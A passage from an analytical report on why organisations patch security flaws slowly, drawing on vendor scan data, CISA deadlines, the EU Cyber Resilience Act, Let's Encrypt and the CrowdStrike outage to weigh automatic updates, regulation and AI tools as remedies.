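Finance is the strongest challenge to the expected ranking. SecurityScorecard's *The Fast and the Frivolous* found that financial organisations took 426 days to fix half of the flaws that an outsider could see in their systems, compared with 270 days for utilities and about 15 months for health care. Finance was the third slowest of 20 sectors, even though banks and insurers have large security budgets and strict regulators, and 89% of financial firms in DSIT's survey called security a high priority for their management.

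The data are now old. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, scanned the internet from early 2019 to early 2022, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed the results. The data cover 1.6 million organisations worldwide but only 2,429 of more than 175,000 vulnerabilities published by then, because a scanner can recognise only some flaws from outside. Cyentia used survival curves, so the figures include flaws that nobody had fixed.

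A more serious problem is that organisations with more than 1,000 open flaws made up 22% of the organisations with any, but held 98.9% of all the flaws. Cyentia's overall curve pools the flaws of every organisation, and its sector curves probably do the same. If so, a sector's figure mostly describes its members with the most flaws.

The time a sector takes to fix half its flaws can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 99 small lenders have 10 flaws each and fix half of them in 30 days, while one insurer has 10,000 flaws and takes 500 days to fix half. The insurer has 91% of the sector's flaws. If each group keeps fixing a constant share of its remaining flaws, the sector takes about 430 days to fix half, although 99 of its 100 members take only 30.

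Within finance, SecurityScorecard found that banks were quick and insurance carriers much slower. Bitsight, another ratings company, points out in *CISA KEV performance in the Financial Sector* that "finance" covers both small regional banks and giant investment banks. Utilities vary just as much. Nuclear power stations reached the half-way mark about a year before wind power companies, and sewage works were also slow, so the 270 days is a very misleading figure for water.

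SecurityScorecard concludes that organisations vary more within sectors than between them, because the sectors' ranges overlap. But each range runs from the day when a quarter of the flaws were gone to the day when three quarters were, so the ranges reflect differences between flaws as well as between organisations. SecurityScorecard's figures for individual organisations support its conclusion better. About 10% fixed half of their flaws within three months, while another 13% took between 18 and 21 months, a far wider gap than the 156 days between utilities and finance.

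Size had a more consistent effect than sector. Organisations with up to 10 employees took 364 days to fix half of their flaws, and those with more than 1,000 employees took 214. This agrees with DSIT's survey, in which large firms were more than twice as likely as businesses in general to have a patching policy.

### Rankings that change with the product

A sector's ranking also depends on the flaw. Tenable studied 17 flaws in the devices that connect company networks to the internet, and reported in April 2025 which industries had repaired them fastest and slowest on average. The table shows some of the results.

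| Product with the flaw | Among the fastest | Among the slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Citrix NetScaler | Consulting, 160 days | Not stated |
| Fortinet FortiOS | Software and technology, 172 days | Consulting, over 260 days |
| SonicWall SonicOS | Engineering, 6 days | Consulting, 52 days |
| Juniper Junos OS | Shipping and transport, 80 days | Food and beverage, over 420 days |
| Ivanti Connect Secure, two flaws used together | Over 260 days | Just under 300 days |
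| Fortinet FortiManager | Not stated | About a week |

Consulting firms were the fastest industry to repair flaws in one product and the slowest in two others. Shipping and transport companies were the fastest on Juniper's devices but among the slowest on a Cisco flaw. Finance was slow in SecurityScorecard's data, but it took an average of 45 days to repair a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' equipment, when most industries needed more than 100.

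The product often affected patching time more than the industry did. Even the slowest industries patched FortiManager in about a week, while the fastest took more than 260 days to patch the two Ivanti flaws. Industry habits can hardly explain this difference, since many of the same industries presumably use both products. More likely causes are the urgency of the warning, the difficulty of the update and the number of people who depend on the device. Tenable's figures are averages from its own customers, so a few forgotten machines could skew them heavily.

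### Maturity and speed

Distinguishing security maturity from patching speed helps explain the slow insurers and the well-organised schools. Security maturity is how far an organisation has the staff, inventory, rules and controls to prevent and respond to attacks. Patching speed is how soon it applies a particular fix to its machines. Maturity should make patching faster, but a mature organisation may also have far more to patch and more reasons to be careful.

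Organisations with more open flaws take much longer to fix them. In SecurityScorecard's data, those with 10 or fewer fixed half in about a month, whereas those with hundreds took about a year. Organisations of every kind typically fixed around 10% of their open flaws each month. At that rate, an organisation with 20 flaws fixes two in a month, while one with 20,000 fixes 2,000 and still has 18,000 left.

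Organisations can also fall behind because their systems are hard to change. An insurer may keep policies for decades in an old system that hundreds of other programs rely on, so it must test each change against all of them. Extra money can pay for more testing, but it does not make the system simple. Regulation can speed up repairs or delay them, because a regulator may demand quick repairs but also punish a bank whose payments stop working for a day.

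Measurements of patching speed can miss the benefits of security spending, depending on which machines they cover. Suppose an insurer has 1,900 laptops that install patches within a week and 100 public servers that take more than a year. A scan from inside the company would show that a typical machine is patched in days. A scan from outside would cover only the servers and rank the company among the slowest. Outside scans can also make restaurants and hotels look better than they are. Many rent their booking and payment systems, and SecurityScorecard notes that flaws in those systems may count against the technology company that runs them.

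A sector that avoids easy flaws can look slower at fixing flaws. Finance had the lowest share of organisations with any visible open flaw, at 48.6%, compared with 62.6% in the information sector. If financial firms remove simple flaws before a scanner finds them, the flaws that are recorded will be harder to fix. Health care's penetration tests show a similar combination of fairly few serious findings and slow repairs, but this explanation is less convincing there because health care was only sixth best.

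Only 17% of UK transport firms have a board member responsible for security, the lowest share of any sector in DSIT's survey, and 26% had looked for outside advice on security. In finance, the figures were 54% and 61%. Yet in a separate survey, transport firms fixed a larger share of their serious penetration-test findings than any other industry. That survey covers different companies, and the transport firms that pay for such tests are surely among the more careful ones. Even so, the low share of transport firms with a board member responsible for security would not have predicted this result.

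Neither measure alone indicates who is safest. An insurer that takes a year to patch an old server may have put it behind a firewall and hired people to watch it, so the flaw is hard to exploit. A small firm may patch its laptops in days but have nobody who would notice an intruder using a stolen password. Organisations that do badly on both measures, with poor maturity and slow patching, are the most likely to become more exposed as attackers improve.

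Qualys' records may greatly undercount the organisations that fall behind. Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) used outside scans to measure repairs in 2023 and found that it took 175 days for half of KEV detections to disappear. In roughly the same period, Qualys' customers closed more than half within four weeks of CISA's listing. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two sources time repairs differently and an outside scanner detects only internet-facing systems. Still, one would expect a difference of that size if organisations without their own scanner often don't know they have a flaw.

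Bitsight found that flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue disappeared much sooner than other flaws, which took 621 days. SecurityScorecard had found no sign that organisations fixed more dangerous flaws faster, but its data end only a few months after CISA launched the catalogue. The catalogue may have helped organisations set better priorities since then, though the two companies also measured danger differently.

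### What each kind of defender lacks

Size and sector are best treated as clues to what an organisation lacks, which may be money, staff, authority over its own systems, or a supplier who still issues patches. A large manufacturer and a tiny charity can both fall behind, but a free AI tool would help the charity far more.

AI can substitute for some staff by explaining warnings, sorting lists of flaws or installing routine updates. But the organisations that most need this help find it hardest to start using it. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54% of respondents named a lack of knowledge and skills as an obstacle to using AI for security. Most of the organisations that DSIT interviewed did not use AI for defence. One small administration firm said it would want AI to have the equivalent of an accountant's qualification before giving it access to the firm's spreadsheets.

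AI helps much less when staff lack the authority to act on advice. A medium-sized wholesaler told DSIT that it had bought a customer database without multi-factor authentication, even though the interviewee had raised the problem beforehand. The firm already had the right advice, and a model would only have repeated it. AI also cannot easily make up for missing patches. A capable model might write a fix for an abandoned program, but the owner would need a way to install it and would have to take responsibility for the result. A fix for a medical device might also need a regulator's approval.

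The table summarises these judgements. The evidence column shows how strong the evidence is that each type of defender lacks the thing named, and the last column assumes the AI tools of late 2026.

| Defender | What it mainly lacks | Strength of the evidence | Whether AI tools supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small firm without IT staff | Staff, and a list of its machines | Strong: a large random survey, though of the UK only | Partly. AI can do routine work once someone sets it up and grants it access |
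| Small firm that relies on a contractor | Authority, because the contractor controls its systems | Moderate: outsourcing is clearly common, but its effect on patching is uncertain | Yes, if the contractor uses AI well. The firm can do little by itself |
| Small charity | Money and staff | Strong on weak controls, moderate on the causes | Partly, if the tool is free and simple. It will not pay for new computers |
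| Primary school | Staff time for regular patching | Moderate: a fair-sized sample, but it measures policies and not repairs | Largely, for ordinary computers |
| Hospital or clinic with medical devices | Authority to interrupt or alter its systems | Moderate: scans and break-in tests agree that repairs are slow, but not on why | Little for the devices, more for office computers |
| Local council | Skilled staff | Weak: the surveys combine councils with other public bodies | Partly |
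| Small water company | Probably staff and money | Weak: figures for utilities hide large differences | Partly for office systems, little for old control equipment |
| Manufacturer with old machines | A supplier who still issues patches | Weak on how common this is, though the problem itself is clear | Hardly. AI can help to isolate the machine |
| Large bank or insurer | Authority to change old, connected systems quickly | Moderate for insurers, which were slow in old outside scans; weak for banks, which were quick | Partly. AI can map and test systems, but managers must approve the risk |
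| Large software company | Little, apart from engineers' time | Moderate: Mozilla's record is good, but it may be unusual | Largely |

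## Ways to protect organisations that are slow to act

The clinic may never have security staff, a full list of its machines or anyone who reads security notices. It can still be fairly safe if other people do most of its security work. When a browser updates itself, nobody at the clinic has to hear about the flaw, approve the fix or wait for the contractor. Automatic updates are the best reason to doubt that slow organisations must fall further behind as attackers improve. If most software updated itself, a small number of suppliers with good AI tools could protect millions of customers, and it would hardly matter that those customers were slow to adopt AI.

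### Protection that needs no decision

A self-updating program regularly checks its maker's server for a newer version. If there is one, the program downloads it, checks a digital signature to confirm that the maker issued it, and installs it, often at the next restart. Customers normally do the last five of the eight steps that lead from a flaw to a protected machine, but with automatic updates they may only have to restart the computer.

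Software that installs its own updates can shorten the delay far more than an AI tool does. In the worked example, AI cut firm B's delay only from 50 days to 36.5, because it sped up just the noticing and testing. If the firm's software installed its own updates within two days of release, attackers who needed five days to produce an exploit would be too late. Qualys' records also suggest this, since organisations typically patched laptops and similar devices in under two weeks but often took several months to patch servers.

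A cloud service runs on the supplier's computers, so the customer has nothing to install. A managed security provider installs updates and watches for intruders on its clients' own machines, and the clients benefit from any AI it uses. Suppliers can also write safer code, which leaves fewer flaws to patch.

### Let's Encrypt

The spread of encrypted web traffic is a well-measured case of protection reaching people who did little to get it. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a website and its visitors so that nobody in between can read or alter it. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, which is a file signed by an organisation that browsers trust to confirm that the encryption key belongs to that site.

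Certificates used to be expensive and awkward. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* that in 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a single site. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, had to repeat the work every year or so, and let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates. Software on the web server requests, installs and renews them automatically. Each certificate lasts only 90 days, partly to push site owners to automate renewal. By January 2019 the service had issued 538 million certificates on a budget of about $3 million a year.

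Over Let's Encrypt's first four years, the share of page loads that used HTTPS roughly doubled, to between 72% and 95%. The service can't have caused most of that increase directly. Its certificates secured only 3.6% of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites mostly used other issuers. Chrome also began to label unencrypted pages as not secure during those years, which gave site owners another reason to switch.

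Aas and colleagues, who created Let's Encrypt, followed about 141,000 sites that stayed popular from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362, and 30,229 of the sites were using Let's Encrypt by the end. Even if all of those had previously been unencrypted, other certificate issuers would account for more than a quarter of the fall.

Let's Encrypt was most widely used among the sites least likely to have specialist staff. It supplied certificates to 5% of encrypted sites among the thousand most popular, but 35% among the top million. Around 200 hosting companies built it into their services, and some very large ones switched on encryption for all their customers. A bakery whose website was hosted by one of those large companies got HTTPS without having to decide anything. Automation also kept the protection working. Only 2.2% of top-million sites with a Let's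 Encrypt certificate had let it expire, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

Aas and colleagues argue that the certificates had to be both free and automated. A non-profit could not give away millions of certificates if its staff had to handle each one, and a hosting company could hardly switch on encryption for all its customers if it had to pay for every certificate. It also mattered that existing browsers accepted the certificates. DANE, an earlier scheme, required both browsers and websites to change. Neither side had much reason to go first, and hardly anyone deployed it.

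Patches are harder to deliver this way because they change the program itself, so a supplier needs to know more about what might break. Certificates all work in much the same way, and installing one rarely stops a website from working. The hosting companies also already controlled their customers' servers, whereas nobody outside the clinic controls all of its machines.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

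Customers do not need to patch flaws that developers remove before release. One way to remove them is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property whatever data it receives. This used to take years of expert work, but AI has greatly reduced the work needed. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components that other programs include.

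Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a method that starts from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes, but it can try only some of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into mathematical statements about every input up to a set size, and Claude wrote the proofs. A separate program checked each step, so relying on the proofs doesn't require trusting Claude.

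Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee that the program finishes without a crash or a memory error on any input under 64 MB. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed, and prepared fixes. One bug, in the XML library libexpat, let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

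These guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" would suggest. They cover only the code that the tests reach, in versions compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that the clinic's computers almost certainly don't have. Fixing a bug in the source code helps users of every processor, but the proof does not automatically carry over. Even a program that never crashes may show a patient's record to the wrong person. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written a few weeks earlier for a company that sells verification, makes the general point that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove.

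Slow organisations will benefit from verified libraries mainly through future products. A device that ships with a verified library has fewer flaws for its owner to patch. Devices already in use still need bug fixes, and each manufacturer that built the library into a product must pass those fixes on, as manufacturers had to do with the OpenSSL fix after Heartbleed.

### Systems that automatic updates miss

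If the clinic switches on automatic updates for its nine computers and its records supplier runs the records program on its own servers, most of the clinic's software stays up to date with little effort. The booking system, which the contractor has to update, and the ultrasound machine remain exposed.

Custom software is even harder for outsiders to protect. If a council paid a contractor ten years ago to write a system for planning applications, no supplier is searching it for flaws on behalf of other customers, so the council has to do all eight steps itself. An AI scanner could be unusually useful here, provided the council kept the source code.

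Updates to medical and industrial equipment can arrive at a dangerous moment or change how the equipment works. A hospital can't let a patient monitor restart itself overnight to install an update, and a factory can't let a furnace's control computer do so either. The manufacturer also has to check that the equipment still measures or moves correctly with the new software, and a regulator may have to approve the update.

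Products that nobody looks after can stay exposed long after a patch exists. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used Bitsight's 2023 scans and found that a 2012 flaw in PHP, a language many websites are written in, was unusually concentrated in schools and universities. Organisations that still had Heartbleed fixed it by CISA's deadline only 0.44% of the time. Owners have probably forgotten the affected servers, so a better patch would not help.

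Other systems have owners who know about them but must approve each change. About 6% of the organisations in the Bitsight data had a critical flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server that many companies run themselves, and they met the three-week deadline for fixing it only about 9% of the time. When an organisation rents its email as a cloud service, the supplier fixes such flaws. Switching to a cloud service might therefore protect an organisation more than an AI tool would, but the organisation has to choose and pay for the move.

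### The CrowdStrike failure

Central delivery can also spread a mistake faster than anyone can stop it. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. The update contained detection rules, not a patch. One rule referred to the 21st item in a list of data, but Falcon supplied only 20 items, so the program tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

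CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That is more than the usual estimate of $4 billion for WannaCry, although the two figures cover different groups of victims.

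Some customers had taken the usual precaution of setting Falcon to stay a version behind, but this did not protect them from the failure because the setting covered the program and not its detection rules. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of machines first and waited for signs of trouble, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive new rules.

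Releasing a patch in stages adds little delay. An extra day hardly matters to firm B, which used to take 50 days, though it could matter when attacks are already under way. The supplier can also learn much more in that day than a single cautious customer can in a month, because it sees whether thousands of different machines keep working. Beattie and colleagues' advice to wait works only if someone else installs the patch first, and staged release ensures that someone does.

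The CrowdStrike failure is a poor reason for a small organisation to switch off automatic updates. If automatic updates put a small clinic out of action once every 20 years, at a cost of $20,000 each time, they would cost it an average of $1,000 a year. If they also halved a 10% annual risk of a $400,000 break-in, they would save it an average of $20,000 a year. The calculation would be different for an operating theatre, where an outage could endanger patients.

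Central delivery also carries a different risk for society as a whole than for a single organisation. When one clinic's computers fail, its patients can go elsewhere, but if every clinic uses the same product, they could all fail at once. An attacker who takes over the supplier can also reach all of its customers. In 2020 intruders hid a back door in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network software, and about 18,000 customers received it. If society relies on central delivery, suppliers therefore need to be much more careful than their customers were.

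### CISA's deadlines

Where updates do not install automatically, a government can order organisations to install them. When CISA launched the KEV catalogue in November 2021, it issued a directive requiring American federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date. From the spring of 2022, the deadline was usually three weeks after listing. Agencies had to report their progress, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the directive did not penalise those that missed the deadline.

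On 10 June 2026, CISA changed how it sets the urgency of repairs, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of each repair on whether people can reach the machine from outside, whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total or only partial control of the machine.

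Agencies have three days to deal with a listed flaw on a publicly exposed machine if attackers can automate the attack or take total control. An unlisted flaw on an exposed machine, or a listed flaw on an internal one, gets the same priority if attackers can do both. Less dangerous flaws can wait 14 or 60 days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that agencies may leave some until the next major upgrade.

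Three days is a very demanding target. On Qualys' latest curve, 68% of instances were still open a week after listing. But Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies do not always have to patch, and may instead disable the vulnerable product or take it off the internet. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder has already got in, which matters because a patch does not remove an attacker who arrived before it, however short the deadline.

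The directive mainly speeds up the decision to patch. A security team that wants to take a system offline can cite a legal order, and can justify postponing minor repairs. The directive also requires agencies to identify every machine that outsiders can reach, but it does not supply staff or find forgotten servers for them.

Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies had 180 days to meet the new deadlines, which takes them to 7 December 2026. CISA was already setting short deadlines before then. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reports that in late October CISA told agencies to patch critical PHP flaws by that Thursday because hackers were exploiting them. It is too early to know how often agencies will meet a three-day deadline.

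The clinic is under no such order, but some of its suppliers may be. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory for its providers by the same date (FedRAMP, 2026). If a provider uses the same systems for all its customers, those outside government should get patches faster too.

### Whether listing made repairs faster

In Bitsight's data, organisations fixed flaws listed in the KEV catalogue about 3.5 times as fast as unlisted ones, but the catalogue may not be the only reason. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers have used it and a remedy exists, so the unlisted group can include flaws that nobody could yet fix. Listed flaws are also more severe, with nearly 60% of those in Bitsight's sample rated critical, the highest rating, compared with 30% of the others.

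Severity does not fully explain why organisations fixed flaws listed in the catalogue faster than unlisted ones. Among critical flaws, they fixed listed ones 2.6 times as fast, and among high-severity flaws, 1.8 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference, which suggests that a listing is not enough by itself to make organisations act.

Among the flaws CISA had listed, organisations fixed those used in ransomware about 2.5 times as fast as the rest. Since both groups were listed, something else must account for that gap, such as news coverage or fear of extortion. The same influences probably explain part of the difference in repair speed between listed and unlisted flaws. In Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*, Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, describes listing only as "associated with" faster repair.

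Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is more informative, because both can read the catalogue but only the agencies must meet its deadlines. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations 34.2%. Across all deadlines, Edwards found that agencies fixed 63% more flaws on time, a gap of about 15 percentage points.

Agencies might have been quicker anyway, because of their budgets or the free scanning they get from CISA. A stronger test would check whether they were equally far ahead on unlisted flaws. However, public bodies in general were slow in the Bitsight data, so being part of government does not seem to explain the agencies' speed. Binding deadlines probably speed up repairs, but the effect of listing alone is much less certain. Even with an order and a one-week deadline, agencies left nearly half of those critical flaws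 open.

Goldstein called the "patch faster" model unsustainable and wanted software companies to release products with fewer flaws. European law has begun to require something similar.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Customers cannot meet a patching deadline if the manufacturer never issues a patch. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, therefore puts duties on the makers of products with digital parts, from routers to office software. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), their main duties are to assess each product's risks, list its software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates for a declared support period. They must also avoid selling products with known exploitable flaws, subject to the risk assessment.

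Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

The rule on automatic updates may be the most useful one for an organisation like the clinic. Where such updates suit the product, the manufacturer must switch them on by default and let users opt out. This protects owners who do nothing, who are often left exposed at present. The Act also eases the shortage of patches by normally requiring at least five years of support.

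Some of the hardest cases fall outside the Act. It exempts medical devices that have their own EU rules, including the clinic's ultrasound machine. Most of the new duties don't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes those products. And if the maker has closed, no law can make it issue a patch.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has already undermined the Act. A product is assessed once, when it enters the market. If an AI agent finds a serious flaw the following week, the product is no longer safe but its certificate is still valid. The duty to fix flaws without delay also fails if attackers exploit them at once. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, in which the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

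That fall in the time between disclosure and exploit may be exaggerated. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, they do not yet include the slowest cases from 2025, because no flaw disclosed that year can have gone 771 days before being exploited. The criticism of the certificate is fair, and buyers should not treat a certificate as a guarantee that a product will still be secure next year. But the criticism matters less than it seems, because manufacturers must fix flaws throughout the support period, whoever finds them. AI should also make it easier for them to do so.

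Mayoral-Vilches wants AI agents to check and defend products continuously, and tested one on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. The agent contained attacks that fully compromised the undefended machines. Two robots are a small sample, and Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents. Continuous defence could still help owners who can't patch their equipment quickly, as long as the agent doesn't interrupt the equipment.

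### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme sets a basic security standard for organisations. To get a certificate, an organisation must have controls in five areas, including patching, which requires it to install important security updates within 14 days. The scheme mainly helps organisations that are willing to act but don't know where to start.

The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 92% fewer insurance claims in a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Government wages cyber campaign as half the UK’s SMEs are breached* (2026). Without the method behind it, this figure is weak evidence that the scheme prevents attacks. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 careful firms and 60 in 1,000 careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect on either. If all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified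 firms will still make 92% fewer claims.

The controls surely do some good, since they close off common ways of breaking in. A better estimate would compare similar firms with and without certification, or the same firms before and after it. The government's yearly survey of medium and large businesses may already contain some of the data. In its latest round, the share that reported following Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30% among businesses and from 19% to 28% among charities.

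Large customers could spread the scheme further by demanding the certificate from their suppliers. So far, few seem to check their suppliers' security closely. Only 28% of the businesses had formally assessed any supplier's security in the past year.

### Earlier access for defenders

Another approach, differential access, is to control who gets powerful AI cyber tools, and when, so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Its advocates would promote low-risk tools to everyone, vet the users of riskier ones, and keep the most dangerous for a few selected defenders. As a rule, the more powerful the model, the more mature a defender's security must be to get it. This reduces the risk of misuse or theft, but it means that less mature organisations, such as a clinic, get access last.

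The table compares four schemes that advocates have suggested.

| Scheme | Who uses the AI | Work it speeds up | What others must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for infrastructure security companies | Many start-ups and established suppliers, with early access and financial incentives | Building tools for power, water and similar services | Operators must buy and deploy the tools |
| Authorisation for researchers | A large number of vetted security researchers | Finding flaws in open-source software and proving that they matter | Maintainers must fix the flaws, and users must install the fixes |
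| Rapid response group | A small group of trusted defenders whose work protects many others | Reducing flaws in software and detecting threats | Customers must install any fix that does not install itself |
| Testing as a service | A few operators, perhaps in government, who run realistic attacks for other organisations | Finding weak points in a particular network | The tested organisation must repair them |

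The restricted programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI already resemble the second and third schemes. Authorising more researchers would help little where maintainers have more reports than they can handle, unless the researchers also write and test fixes. The first scheme addresses the lack of products that suit old industrial systems. It might raise the level that adoption eventually reaches in those sectors, much as locally bred hybrids did for corn in the American South.

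A testing service would give a clinic a far better view of its weaknesses than it could buy for itself. But health care organisations that had paid for such tests fixed only 57% of the serious problems the tests found. A service that only reported problems would probably leave many of its weakest users as exposed as before. It would protect them better if the testers also helped with repairs.

A head start for a rapid response group can help even slow customers. In the worked example, attackers without AI take 30 days to produce an exploit, and firm B with AI takes 36.5 days to patch. The firm is therefore exposed for 6.5 days, compared with 31.5 once attackers also have AI. Firm B gets the full benefit only if attackers remain without the model for at least 25 days after the patch's release, because they need another 5 days to produce the exploit once they have it. Open-weight models are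 some months behind the leading ones, so a head start of that length is realistic. The head start is temporary, however, and firm B gains lasting protection only if it uses the time to speed up its patching or replace old systems.

### Helping the clinic or its suppliers

Giving a tool to a clinic solves different problems from giving it to the company that makes the clinic's booking system, because only the company can fix flaws in the system's code. Suppose a government can pay either for two more engineers at that company, which serves 2,000 clinics, or for direct help to 100 clinics. The engineers' fixes protect all 2,000 clinics if the booking system updates itself, but only 600 if each clinic has to install them and 30% do so in time.

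Those figures seem to favour helping the supplier in either case, but they count only protection against flaws in one product. Direct help can cover everything at a clinic, including forgotten computers and shared passwords. It makes most sense where fixes exist but the clinic has not installed them, while helping the supplier makes most sense where fixes don't exist yet or will install automatically.

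A free AI subscription is probably the wrong subsidy for the clinic. After simple filtering, the AI bill for reading its logs came to about $300 a year, so paying it would change little. Setup is the larger obstacle. In the earlier example with four times as many attacks, a consultant's fee of more than $10,000 made doing nothing the clinic's best choice.

If the consultant charged $12,000, a one-off grant of $3,000 would make the spending worthwhile in the first year. The clinic's risk of a break-in would fall from 10% to 5%. A break-in would cost its patients $1.2 million, so their expected losses would fall by $60,000. These numbers are invented, but a small payment towards the set-up can plausibly do more than a large discount on the software. For the ultrasound machine, the money would be better spent on hiring someone to separate it from the rest of the network, and eventually on a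 new machine.
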